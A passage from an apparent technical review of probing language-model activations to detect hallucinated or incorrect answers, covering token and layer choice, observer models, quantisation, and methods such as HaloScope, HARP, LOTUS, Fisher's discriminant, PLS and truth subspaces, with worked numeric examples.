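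*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of those responses were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise. Across questions, surface features predicted correctness about as well as the activations did, but the activations still held a signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question.

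### One token or an average

Averaging over T answer tokens has a simple interpretation when the probe is linear. With h̄ for the average activation and h(t) for the activation at token t,

w·h̄ + b = (1/T) Σ ( w·h(t) + b )

The probe's score for the average activation, before the logistic function turns it into a probability, is the average of its scores for the individual tokens. Suppose a probe gives −1 to tokens in supported text and +3 to tokens in unsupported text. A fully supported 40-token response scores −1. If 8 of the 40 tokens are unsupported, the average rises to −0.2. The last token would still score −1 if it lay outside the unsupported span and its activation contained no information about that span. Attention can carry this information to later tokens, but a particular token may not receive it.

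In Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison, averaging activations across tokens outperformed using a single position in all 28 combinations of observer and layer, by at least 0.070. When each method used its best layer, averaging outperformed the second-last response token by 0.100 to 0.123.

Liu and colleagues found much smaller differences between averaging and using the last token. One possible reason is that TriviaQA answers are usually single words or short phrases, so there is little to average over and any error is likely to be near the end. Another is that their classifiers also received 20 features of the token probabilities, which would reduce the effect of any change in the activations. Averaging therefore seems most useful for long responses in which an error can appear anywhere.

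An average over a long response can also dilute an error confined to a few tokens. If one token in a 200-token response scores +3 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.98. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) avoids this by averaging only over the tokens that contain the answer. In one of its tasks, these are identifiers from public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, excluding any copied from the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the study uses only the token for the answer letter. Some responses, however, contain no suitable tokens. In the identifier task, 600 responses received no vector for this reason, including 477 that only repeated identifiers from the prompt.

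Using activations from more tokens does not necessarily help. Klassert joined the activations of the first and last tokens, which doubles the input, and found no consistent gain over the best single token. Klassert also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, on the activations of every token from the start of the code to the end of the response. The network did worse than the best single token on LiveCodeBench for all four models, by 0.010 to 0.106. The full sequence includes the last code token's activation, so the drop in performance must come from the difficulty of training the larger probe.

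### One layer or several

Middle layers generally work better than the last one. Rathmayr and colleagues raised the AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078 by switching from the final layer to a selected middle layer. The selected layers were at or just past the midpoint. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it was the 16th from the end. They searched only the upper half of each model, and Llama's selected layer was the earliest one they tried, so an even earlier layer might do better. Liu and colleagues also found that the middle layer was generally better than the last, though by a smaller margin. They suggest that the last layer relates more to the next token than to the sentence as a whole.

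The best depth varies by model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained a probe on every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of natural-language questions and claims, linear probes worked best between layers 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral models, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 in a Qwen model. Performance changes little around these layers, and Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with the best layer for each dataset.

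How researchers choose the layer also affects the reported accuracy. Aiersilan reports the AUROC of the layer that scored best on the test items, about 80 per dataset. Because there are around 30 layers to choose from, some of the best layer's lead is likely due to chance. Rathmayr and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training data.

Liu and colleagues advise against using every layer at once, which would remove the need to choose, because it gives the classifier too many inputs. Even at a single token, 32 layers of 4,096 entries give 131,072 inputs, almost nine for every response in RAGTruth's training set. They instead take the middle-layer activations of the question and the answer, and select 300 individual entries before training the classifier. They choose 100 using a regression that sets most weights to zero, 100 with the highest mutual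 information with the correctness label, and 100 with the strongest correlation with it. This selection is also a projection, but onto coordinate axes of the activation space instead of onto new directions.

### The answering model or a second model

In 2024, Liu and colleagues probed a separate model, Gemma 7B, that had not generated the response. Rathmayr and colleagues also probe a separate model, and write that they know of no earlier work that does so. The method's main advantage is that it needs only the text of the answer, so it also works for models whose weights are not public. Its disadvantage is that the second model's activations cannot show how the first one arrived at its answer. Rathmayr and colleagues do not test a probe on the generating models' own activations, so their results don't show how much this matters.

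The second model does not need to be large. Liu and colleagues found that larger models gave better estimates, but estimates from Gemma 2B's activations were still better than those from a classifier that used only Llama 2 7B's token probabilities. In the Grounding Probe study, the 14-billion-parameter observer's AUROC was only 0.015 higher than the 3-billion-parameter observer's.

Rathmayr and colleagues found that probing a second model's activations worked better than asking that model for a verdict. They asked each observer, at the same numeric precision, whether any part of the response lacked support in the context, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. This score's AUROC was 0.661 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.728 for the largest and 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance. The probe's AUROC was higher in all four models, by at least 0.166.

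This comparison favours the probe. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single prompt, which they did not tune for any of the models, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. The probe also learned from 15,090 labelled responses, which reflect the annotators' standard for what counts as unsupported, while the prompt included no examples. The trained probe is a much better detector than this untuned prompt, but it is unknown how much of the gap comes from information that the model could not express in an answer.

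### Replay, precision and quantisation

Researchers often generate answers with one program and extract activations with another. Klassert generated code with vLLM, which is built for speed and does not give access to activations, then ran the saved prompts and responses through the same models in the Transformers library, which does. Since every token is already known, one pass over the text produces all the activations. These activations only approximate the ones that produced the answer. Although the two should in theory be equal, Klassert found small but significant differences in token probabilities between the two programs.

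A probe can perform worse if the numeric precision differs between training and testing. Rathmayr and colleagues ran their observers with 16-bit numbers for both, but when they accidentally mixed precisions during development, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. The largest drop exceeds the gain from averaging instead of using the second-last token. The mismatch must therefore have changed the ranking of the responses, not just shifted all their scores. Changing the machine without changing the precision had no measurable effect.

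Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, raises the same problem. Aiersilan ran all three models with 4-bit weights, which shrinks the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to about 5.5 gigabytes. Linear probes trained and tested on these models had an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 on answers supplied by the benchmarks, so probes can be accurate on quantised activations. But Aiersilan had no full-precision baseline, so the results don't show how much quantisation reduces accuracy, or whether a probe trained at full precision still works on a quantised model. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test their released probes on quantised models either.

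The input template must be the same in training and use, down to the space before the response, because changing that space can change how the text splits into tokens. Layer numbers are also ambiguous. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, the chosen layer is number 19 when counting from zero, but its output is entry 20 in the software's list of activations because entry 0 holds the output of the embedding matrix.

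Memory limits can also change which answers a study includes. Klassert capped responses at 4,000 tokens, partly to keep extracting activations feasible, and excluded those from which no program could be recovered. For one model, NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Nano, this removed 5,246 of 10,550 responses on LiveCodeBench, many because long reasoning had used up the token limit. The model's reported AUROC of 0.891 therefore applies only to the remaining half.

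## Subspaces found without correctness labels

The activation at a single layer and token has thousands of entries. Some methods project it onto a smaller subspace chosen without correctness labels. The directions that define this subspace can come from the activations of unlabelled answers, the model's unembedding matrix, or summaries of several layers at once. All the methods below still use correctness labels in some other step.

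### HaloScope

A chat service produces huge numbers of answers that nobody checks. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, train a classifier on such answers. They take the activation at the last token of each answer, subtract the mean over all N answers, and stack the results into a matrix with N rows and d columns. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the principal directions v(1), v(2) and so on, with singular values σ(1), σ(2) and so on. If f is an answer's activation after subtracting the mean, its score is

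ζ = (1/k) Σ σ(j) (v(j)·f)², with the sum over j from 1 to k

In the earlier toy example with d = 3, the first two singular values were 4 and 2.83, and the new activation had coordinates 2.12 and −1. With k = 2, its score is (4 × 4.5 + 2.83 × 1) / 2 = 10.4. An activation close to the mean would score close to zero.

Du and colleagues provisionally label answers that score above a threshold T "wrong" and the others "right", then train a small neural network on these labels. The network's input is the whole activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B, rather than the k coordinates. The method therefore uses the subspace only to label the training answers, not to score new ones. Du and colleagues choose the layer, k and T using 100 further question-answer pairs, whose correctness labels come from an automatic comparison with reference answers.

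The score treats distance from the mean as a sign of error, which makes sense only if most answers are right. Suppose that along one direction all right answers lie at 0 and all wrong ones at 5. If 80% are right, the mean is 1, so right answers have a squared distance of 1 and wrong ones 16. If half are right, both have a squared distance of 6.25 and the score can't separate them. If only 20% are right, the mean is 4 and the order reverses, so the method would label every right answer "wrong". Du and colleagues state that they expect a small to moderate share of hallucinations.

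With Llama 2 7B, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.774 on TriviaQA. On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, it reached 0.940. A classifier trained on real labels reached 0.810 on TruthfulQA, so using provisional labels instead appears to reduce AUROC only slightly. But these figures are noisy. Using 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512 lowered the TruthfulQA result to 0.755, and a different random split of the data gave 0.764.

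Du and colleagues also varied k from 1 to 10 on TruthfulQA and found that a moderate value worked best. They take this to support their assumption that a few directions distinguish hallucinated answers. Since k affects only the provisional labels, the result does not show that a classifier could work with k inputs. Using ζ itself as the uncertainty score, without the neural network, gave a lower AUROC on all four datasets. One likely reason is that the network can use directions outside the subspace that vary with correctness, as long as the provisional labels are right more often than not.

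### HaloScope in a later benchmark

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared HaloScope with 15 other detectors on newer models and 17 datasets. HaloScope did much worse there. Its average AUROC on the question-answering datasets was 0.566 to 0.609 across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on correctness labels, reached 0.740 to 0.810. This supervised classifier beat HaloScope in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task type. Even perplexity, which is computed from only the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, reached 0.666 to 0.760 on question answering.

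The benchmark differs from the original study in several ways that could contribute to the drop. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers, and their tasks include code, summaries and tool use. They average activations over the answer tokens by default, whereas Du and colleagues designed HaloScope for the last token.

A benchmark also has to decide which end of a label-free score means "wrong". Li and colleagues list HaloScope as fitted to pseudo-labels, which are provisional labels it assigns itself. For CCS, which also learns a direction without labels, they say they use the training labels to decide whether to flip the score. No AUROC in their main table is below 0.5, although several are within 0.01 of it. Methods that weak should sometimes fall below 0.5 by chance, so Li and colleagues probably used labels to set the direction of other scores too, perhaps including HaloScope's.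 That would hide the reversal that occurs when most answers are wrong.

### HARP

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, need no answers at all to find their subspace. They apply the singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix W:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns v(1) to v(d) of V together span the activation space, so any final hidden state h is a sum of steps along them, h = Σ a(i) v(i), where a(i) = v(i)·h. Multiplying by W gives the logits:

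Wh = Σ σ(i) a(i) u(i)

Each column u(i) of U has length 1, so the hidden state's component along v(i) contributes a vector of length σ(i)|a(i)| to the logits. Suppose d = 3, the singular values are 10, 5 and 0.1, and the state's coordinates are 1, 2 and 3. The contributions then have lengths 10, 10 and 0.3, so the largest coordinate affects the logits far less than the other two.

A direction with a singular value of exactly zero would have no effect on the logits. Real unembedding matrices rarely have any, so Hu and colleagues keep the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which are markedly smaller than the rest. If these are the columns of V_R, the projection is

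z = V_Rᵀh

For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, 5% is about 179 of 3,584 directions, and for Llama 3.1 8B about 205 of 4,096. Because of the final normalisation, writing to such directions can still change the output, as entropy neurons do.

Hu and colleagues train the detector on correctness labels for ten generated answers per question, so HARP is supervised, even though its subspace is found without labels. The detector is a small neural network that scores each token from its z, and the answer's score is the highest of these. For the false claim that the capital of the United States is Shanghai, the token "Shanghai" scores 0.73, while every token in the correct answer scores below 0.01. Unlike HaloScope's classifier, the network takes only the projected coordinates as input.

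On TriviaQA, Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.928 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.853 for the best competing method, and 0.929 for Llama, compared with 0.763. None of the six competing methods trains a classifier on correctness labels, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from the projection and how much from the labels.

The published figure is also too high as an estimate for new questions. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, found that HARP's released code divides answers, not questions, between training and test. With ten answers per question and 75% of answers in the training set, the chance that a question has answers in both sets is

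1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.944

A detector can then do well by recognising questions from its training set. Sharma and colleagues ran the released code on answers they generated themselves. On TriviaQA with the Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.925 with the original split and 0.888 when the training and test sets shared no questions. Across two models and four datasets, removing the overlap lowered the AUROC by 0.038 to 0.133. The largest drop was on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where the AUROC with Qwen fell from 0.810 to 0.677.

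### The size and name of HARP's subspace

Hu and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 1,024 directions and found that 256 worked best. That is 7.1% of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions and 6.3% of Llama's 4,096, though they describe it as about 5%. The 1,024 weakest directions include the 256 weakest, so the larger subspace contains all the information in the smaller one, and its lower accuracy must come from the classifier. Hu and colleagues suggest overfitting as one reason. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they may have chosen 256 partly because it did well on the test set.

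Hu and colleagues also compared HARP's weak directions with two alternatives on NQ-Open and TruthfulQA. The weak directions gave AUROCs of 0.840 to 0.894. The same number of unprojected hidden-state features gave 0.629 to 0.735, and randomly chosen columns of V gave 0.595 to 0.758. The weak directions therefore worked much better for a fixed number of inputs. The comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses the full hidden state, so it doesn't test their suggestion that the discarded 95% is mostly noise.

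They call the weak directions the "reasoning subspace" and the rest the "semantic subspace". Their idea is that a model reasons internally and its output expresses only part of the result, so whatever the unembedding ignores must be a trace of the reasoning. Three of their experiments are relevant to this idea.

Removing the weak components from the final state left the chosen tokens at or near the top of the ranking, so these components have little direct effect on the next token. The same would be true of any direction with a tiny singular value, whatever it encodes.

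In the first three layers of the Qwen model, the dominant direction of the activations lies mainly in the strong directions, but it shifts towards the weak directions in the last three layers, so late layers do write to the weak directions. Reasoning could explain this, but so could the entropy neurons in the last layer.

The remaining experiment uses a single question about the capital of "Epsilon", a fictitious city. The unmodified model gave a made-up answer. When Hu and colleagues removed 8 to 64 weak directions at layer 22 or 23, the model mostly responded that it lacked the information. It also declined to answer when they removed 16 or 32 weak directions in an early layer. They did not test removing random directions as a control. It is also unclear why removing the weak directions should improve the answer if those directions held the model's reasoning.

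None of these experiments included a comparison of multi-step and single-step questions, or involved checking the coordinates for intermediate results. The link between the "reasoning subspace" and reasoning is therefore still a hypothesis. The directions may predict errors for other reasons, and Liang and colleagues found that nearly all the information about correctness in the weak directions is also in the strong ones.

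### LOTUS

Sharma and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, draws on nine layers and all the answer tokens. Their aim is to avoid betting on one position in advance. For each layer and each of the d entries of the activation, they record three kinds of summary over the answer tokens:

- the maximum
- the 95th and 5th percentiles
- the 95th and 5th percentiles of the change from one layer to the next

Unlike an average, the maximum can reveal an error confined to one token. Each kind of summary forms a matrix with one row per layer, except that the matrix of changes has one row per step between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrices are 9 × 4,096, 9 × 8,192 and 8 × 8,192, a total of 176,128 numbers per answer.

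LOTUS reduces each matrix with a Tucker-2 decomposition, which extends PCA to tables of numbers by compressing the rows and the columns separately. Let X be one answer's matrix after rescaling. The method looks for a few layer directions, the columns of A, and a few feature directions, the columns of B, that maximise

Σ ‖AᵀXB‖², with the sum over the training answers

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The columns of A have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are those of B. In practice, LOTUS computes A from the leading eigenvectors of Σ XXᵀ and B from those of Σ XᵀX. The small matrix that replaces X is called the core:

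G = AᵀXB

For example, an answer with two layers and three features might have an X with rows (1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 2). If A has the single column (1, 1)/√2, which weights both layers equally, then AᵀX = (4, 4, 2)/√2 = (2.83, 2.83, 1.41). If the columns of B are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), the core is (4, 1.41), which reduces the six numbers in X to two.

PCA could also produce two numbers from the six, but each of its directions would have a separate weight for every combination of layer and feature. In a Tucker-2 decomposition, that weight is always a layer weight multiplied by a feature weight. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the number of values that define the projection from 52.2 million to 1.31 million. It also makes the projection less flexible, because one coordinate cannot use only feature 7 from layer 16 and only feature 12 from layer 20.

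LOTUS keeps 64 feature directions for each matrix, with five layer directions each for the maxima and the percentiles and four for the changes. The three cores hold 320 + 320 + 256 = 896 numbers. A random forest, which averages 200 decision trees, learns from these numbers and the correctness labels. The labels also affect the subspace indirectly, because Sharma and colleagues use them to restrict training to questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts.

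They compared LOTUS with other detectors on the same generated answers, with no question in both training and test. ACT-ViT, the strongest competitor, is a supervised detector that uses a small transformer to read activations from many layers and tokens. The AUROC values were as follows:

| Model and dataset | HaloScope | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, NQ-Open | 0.605 | 0.677 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
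| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.854 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.742 | 0.888 | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TyDiQA-GP | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.828 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 0.617 | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.694 | 0.796 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.714 | 0.825 | 0.878 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.825 |

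LOTUS beat HARP in all eight cases and ACT-ViT in six, though two of those six were practically ties. HaloScope's 0.515 on TyDiQA-GP with Llama 3.1 8B is far below the 0.940 that Du and colleagues reported with Llama 2 7B. Hu and colleagues got a similarly low 0.533 in their own run with Llama 3.1 8B.

LOTUS also separates right and wrong answers to the same question, so recognising hard questions or topics can't explain all of its accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues compared only such pairs on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, its AUROC was between 0.813 and 0.881. HARP's AUROC was 0.678 on TruthfulQA for both models, about ten points lower than over all pairs.

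### How much the Tucker decomposition contributes

LOTUS and HARP use different layers, token summaries, classifiers and subspaces, so the table doesn't show which difference accounts for LOTUS's lead. The classifier matters a good deal on TruthfulQA. When Sharma and colleagues replaced LOTUS's random forest with logistic regression, the AUROC there fell from 0.878 to 0.802 for Qwen and from 0.892 to 0.794 for Llama, which is almost exactly HARP's result. On TriviaQA, logistic regression did slightly better than the random forest.

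The Tucker-2 decomposition itself adds little accuracy. Sharma and colleagues replaced it with ordinary PCA on the flattened matrices, keeping the 896 coordinates and the random forest. On TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, the AUROC rose or fell by at most 0.008. With fewer training questions, the Tucker-2 version was often ahead, once by 0.051, but in that case PCA had too few training answers to produce all 896 coordinates.

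LOTUS does not need all 896 numbers per answer. Using one layer direction instead of five reduced them to 192 and lowered the AUROC by at most 0.012, so a single weighted combination of the layers keeps most of the useful signal. Keeping all five layer directions but reducing the feature directions from 64 to eight left 112 numbers and lowered the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.016.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how widely the activations spread, using Qwen's answers on TyDiQA-GP. In each of the nine layers, the 64 leading directions explained about 65% of the variance for right answers but only 52% to 56% for wrong ones. They summarise the spread by the effective rank, which equals m when the variance is split equally among m directions. The effective rank was about twice as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and still at least 1.5 times as high when each wrong answer came from the same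 question as a right one. This fits poorly with the intuition behind HaloScope, that a small subspace can capture hallucinated answers. It also means that a subspace chosen for its variance describes right answers more completely than wrong ones.

### When the signal has low variance

Topic, answer length and writing style can all produce large differences between activations. PCA keeps these differences, but it can discard the signal of correctness if that signal lies in a direction of low variance.

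Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The topic coordinate has variance 100 and the same distribution for right and wrong answers. The correctness coordinate is normally distributed within each class, with variance 1 and a mean of −1 for right answers and +1 for wrong ones. If the classes are equally common, the correctness coordinate has a total variance of 1 + 1 = 2, where the second 1 comes from the distance between the class means.

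PCA with one component keeps the topic coordinate, which has 100/102, or 98%, of the variance. Any score based on it has an AUROC of 0.5. The correctness coordinate alone would do far better. The difference between a random wrong answer and a random right one has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A rule such as "keep 95% of the variance" would throw away the entire signal while appearing to lose almost nothing.

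HaloScope's score would fail here even with k = 2, because it squares each coordinate, and the square of the correctness coordinate has the same distribution whether the coordinate's mean is −1 or +1. The provisional labels would then be unrelated to correctness, so the final classifier could not learn to predict correctness from them, even though it takes the full activation as input.

Rescaling the entries, as LOTUS does, only partly helps. It stops a single entry with huge values from dominating, and it would remove the topic coordinate's advantage in the two-coordinate example. But if a topic shifts a thousand entries together, the direction they share still has a very large variance after each entry is rescaled.

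HARP avoids this problem because it does not use the variance of the activations, but it would discard the difference between right and wrong answers if that difference lay along directions that strongly affect the logits. Directions with high variance or a weak effect on the logits may also be unrelated to correctness.

In practice, high-variance directions do carry some of the signal. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the Tucker-2 decomposition with a random projection to 896 coordinates, the AUROC fell by between 0.024 and 0.052 on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. Part of that gap may come from the random forest, whose trees split on one coordinate at a time and so have more trouble when each coordinate mixes many influences. Keeping more components lowers the risk of losing a weak signal, but each one adds a weight for the probe to fit. In the two-coordinate example, a probe trained on both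 components with correctness labels would recover the full 0.92.

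## Subspaces fitted to correctness labels

Fitting to correctness labels can find a direction that PCA would discard. In the two-coordinate example above, the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers points along the correctness coordinate, no matter how much the topic varies.

### Difference of means and Fisher's discriminant

The simplest supervised method uses the mean-shift direction

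δ = μ(wrong) − μ(right)

where each μ is the average activation of one class, and takes δ·h as the uncertainty score. Among all directions of the same length, δ gives the widest gap between the average scores of wrong and right answers. It ignores how much the scores vary within each class.

Fisher's linear discriminant takes this variation into account. Let C be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the entries of an activation vary together around their class average. The method chooses w to maximise

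(w·δ)² / (wᵀCw)

which is the squared gap between the class averages divided by the variance within the classes. The solution is

w = C⁻¹δ

Suppose four right answers have the activations (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 4), and four wrong ones have (3, 0), (4, 2), (6, 2) and (7, 4). The class averages are (2, 2) and (5, 2), so δ = (3, 0) and the projection onto δ depends only on the first coordinate. Its values are 0, 1, 3 and 4 for right answers and 3, 4, 6 and 7 for wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

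Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 2.5, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 2. The inverse of C has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2.5), so C⁻¹δ = (6, −6), which is 45 degrees away from δ. Fisher's score is therefore proportional to the first coordinate minus the second. This difference is between −1 and 1 for right answers and between 2 and 4 for wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it carries no information about correctness by itself, but subtracting it cancels variation that the two coordinates share.

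The two methods agree for any δ if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all entries vary equally and independently. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, point out that real activations are far from this. But C is hard to estimate: for d = 4,096 it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. Shrinkage replaces it with

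(1 − λ)C + λcI

where I is the identity matrix, c is the average variance and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this gives Fisher's direction, and at λ = 1 the mean shift.

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using right and wrong answers supplied by three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.834 for the mean shift, 0.920 for Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage and 0.952 for regularised logistic regression. All three methods score an answer by projecting its activations onto a single direction, so the gap shows that the choice of direction matters. The paper describes it as a gap between one-dimensional and full-dimensional classifiers, but it doesn't show that the score needs more dimensions.

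In the same study, removing the mean-shift direction from the activations lowered the AUROC to 0.499, which Lee and colleagues take as confirmation that the direction is necessary. For a linear probe, this result is guaranteed, because removing the direction gives both classes the same average in the training data, and the logistic loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero. In the small example, removing the first coordinate leaves only the second, which has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own, even though including it raised the AUROC from 0.875 to 1.

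### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) finds several directions. The first is the one along which the activations have the greatest covariance with the label. If y is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and π is the share of wrong answers, then

cov(w·h, y) = π(1 − π) w·δ

so the first direction is again the mean shift. To find the next, PLS subtracts from every entry of the activation whatever the first coordinate predicts about it, and looks for the direction along which the remainder has the greatest covariance with the label. It repeats this until it has k directions.

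In the example with eight answers, the best prediction of the second coordinate rises by 0.42 for each unit of the first. Subtracting 0.42 times the first coordinate from the second leaves a remainder that averages 1.16 for right answers and −0.11 for wrong ones. This remainder covaries with the label, although the second coordinate itself did not. A least-squares regression on both PLS coordinates then gives Fisher's direction, (1, −1). In general, PLS regression gives the mean shift at k = 1 and Fisher's direction when it uses every dimension, so a small k acts as regularisation, much like a large λ.

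In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied PLS to 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and got the best results with two to eight directions. Within these subspaces, classifiers that model the covariance did no better than one that compares an activation's distances to the two class averages. This seems to conflict with the gain that Lee and colleagues got from shrinkage. One likely explanation for the difference is that the later PLS directions already correct for part of the covariance.

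Fitting PLS to correctness labels does not give each coordinate a meaning. Cho and colleagues note that the method fixes the subspace only up to rotation, so rotated axes would describe it equally well. They leave open what the individual directions represent.

### A two-dimensional truth subspace

In related work, researchers fit directions to the truth of statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and later work showed that it failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced such failures to a second direction whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated.

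They used statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", together with negated versions. For each one they took the activation at the last token, in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, and modelled it as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further out than false ones, but with negated statements the order is reversed.

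Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the solution needs only averages. Let D(aff) be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and D(neg) the same difference for negated statements. Then

t_G = (D(aff) + D(neg)) / 4

t_P = (D(aff) − D(neg)) / 4

The model also explains why a direction fitted to affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Such a direction is proportional to t_G + t_P, whereas the difference between true and false negated statements is proportional to t_G − t_P. Their product is

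(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If the two directions have equal length, the product is zero, so true and false negated statements get the same score. For example, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), the affirmative direction is (1, 1), which gives true affirmative statements a score of 2, false affirmative statements −2, and all negated statements 0. If t_P is longer than t_G, true negated statements score lower than false ones.

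Bürger and colleagues tested the directions by fitting them on all topics but one and applying them to the topic left out. The AUROC for t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. In a separate analysis, they subtracted the topic averages and averaged the activations of true and false statements separately, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. The first two principal directions then explained more than 60% of the variance, compared with about 10% in the raw activations, and closely matched t_G and t_P. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no prominent third direction.

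After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a linear classifier could still separate true and false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some of the remaining signal is therefore specific to a topic. They conclude only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional.

### How many directions truth occupies

A model may also have no basis for classifying a statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built such statements from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Using 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one linear probe for each class (true, false and neither) to separate it from the other two.

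If the "true" and "false" directions were exact opposites, their effective rank would be 1. The measured value was 1.93 for the paper's own method, which generalised best, and 1.73 for a standard linear classifier. The directions are clearly not opposites, but one direction may still be enough to separate true from false. The averages of two classes always lie on one line, and the third class can tilt the probes away from that line. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and those in the third class at (0, −1), in equal numbers. The difference between each class and the average of the other two is (1.5, 0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, 0.5) for "false". These differences have a cosine of −0.8, although the first coordinate alone separates true from false perfectly.

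A probe might also identify the third class by its unfamiliar invented names instead of by the model's missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the statements in this class are only a stand-in for facts a model has not learned.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and computes the SVD of the differences between their activations in 14 small models. It uses the first singular direction as the truth axis. Swapping the labels within a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, so the axis does not depend on which sentence is labeled true. Someone still has to write pairs that differ in truth, and labels are needed to determine which end of the axis means "true".

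The single axis had a lower AUROC than a regularised probe on the full activation in every model, by 0.007 to 0.150. Vicidomini interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes up more dimensions in models that know fewer of the facts, and states that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge grows. The published values only partly support this. The two Llama 3.2 models fit the pattern, but in the Granite and Gemma families the model that knew more facts had the larger gap, slightly larger in Granite and much larger in Gemma. The full probe is also linear and so uses only one direction, which means the gap measures how much worse the chosen direction performs than a better one, as with the mean shift and Fisher's discriminant.

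Negation gives stronger evidence for a second dimension. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, so t_P was longer than t_G. When Vicidomini mixed both kinds of pairs, the first SVD direction nearly coincided with t_P and overlapped little with t_G. A method that picks the largest difference between true and false statements can therefore find a direction that does not separate them.

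The last token of the sentence affects the result. Both sentences of a pair normally end in a full stop, and when it was removed, so that they ended in different words, the average gap between the axis and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. Vicidomini attributes the apparent single dimension in that case to the words themselves, not to any judgement of whether the sentences are true.

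### Truth is not confidence

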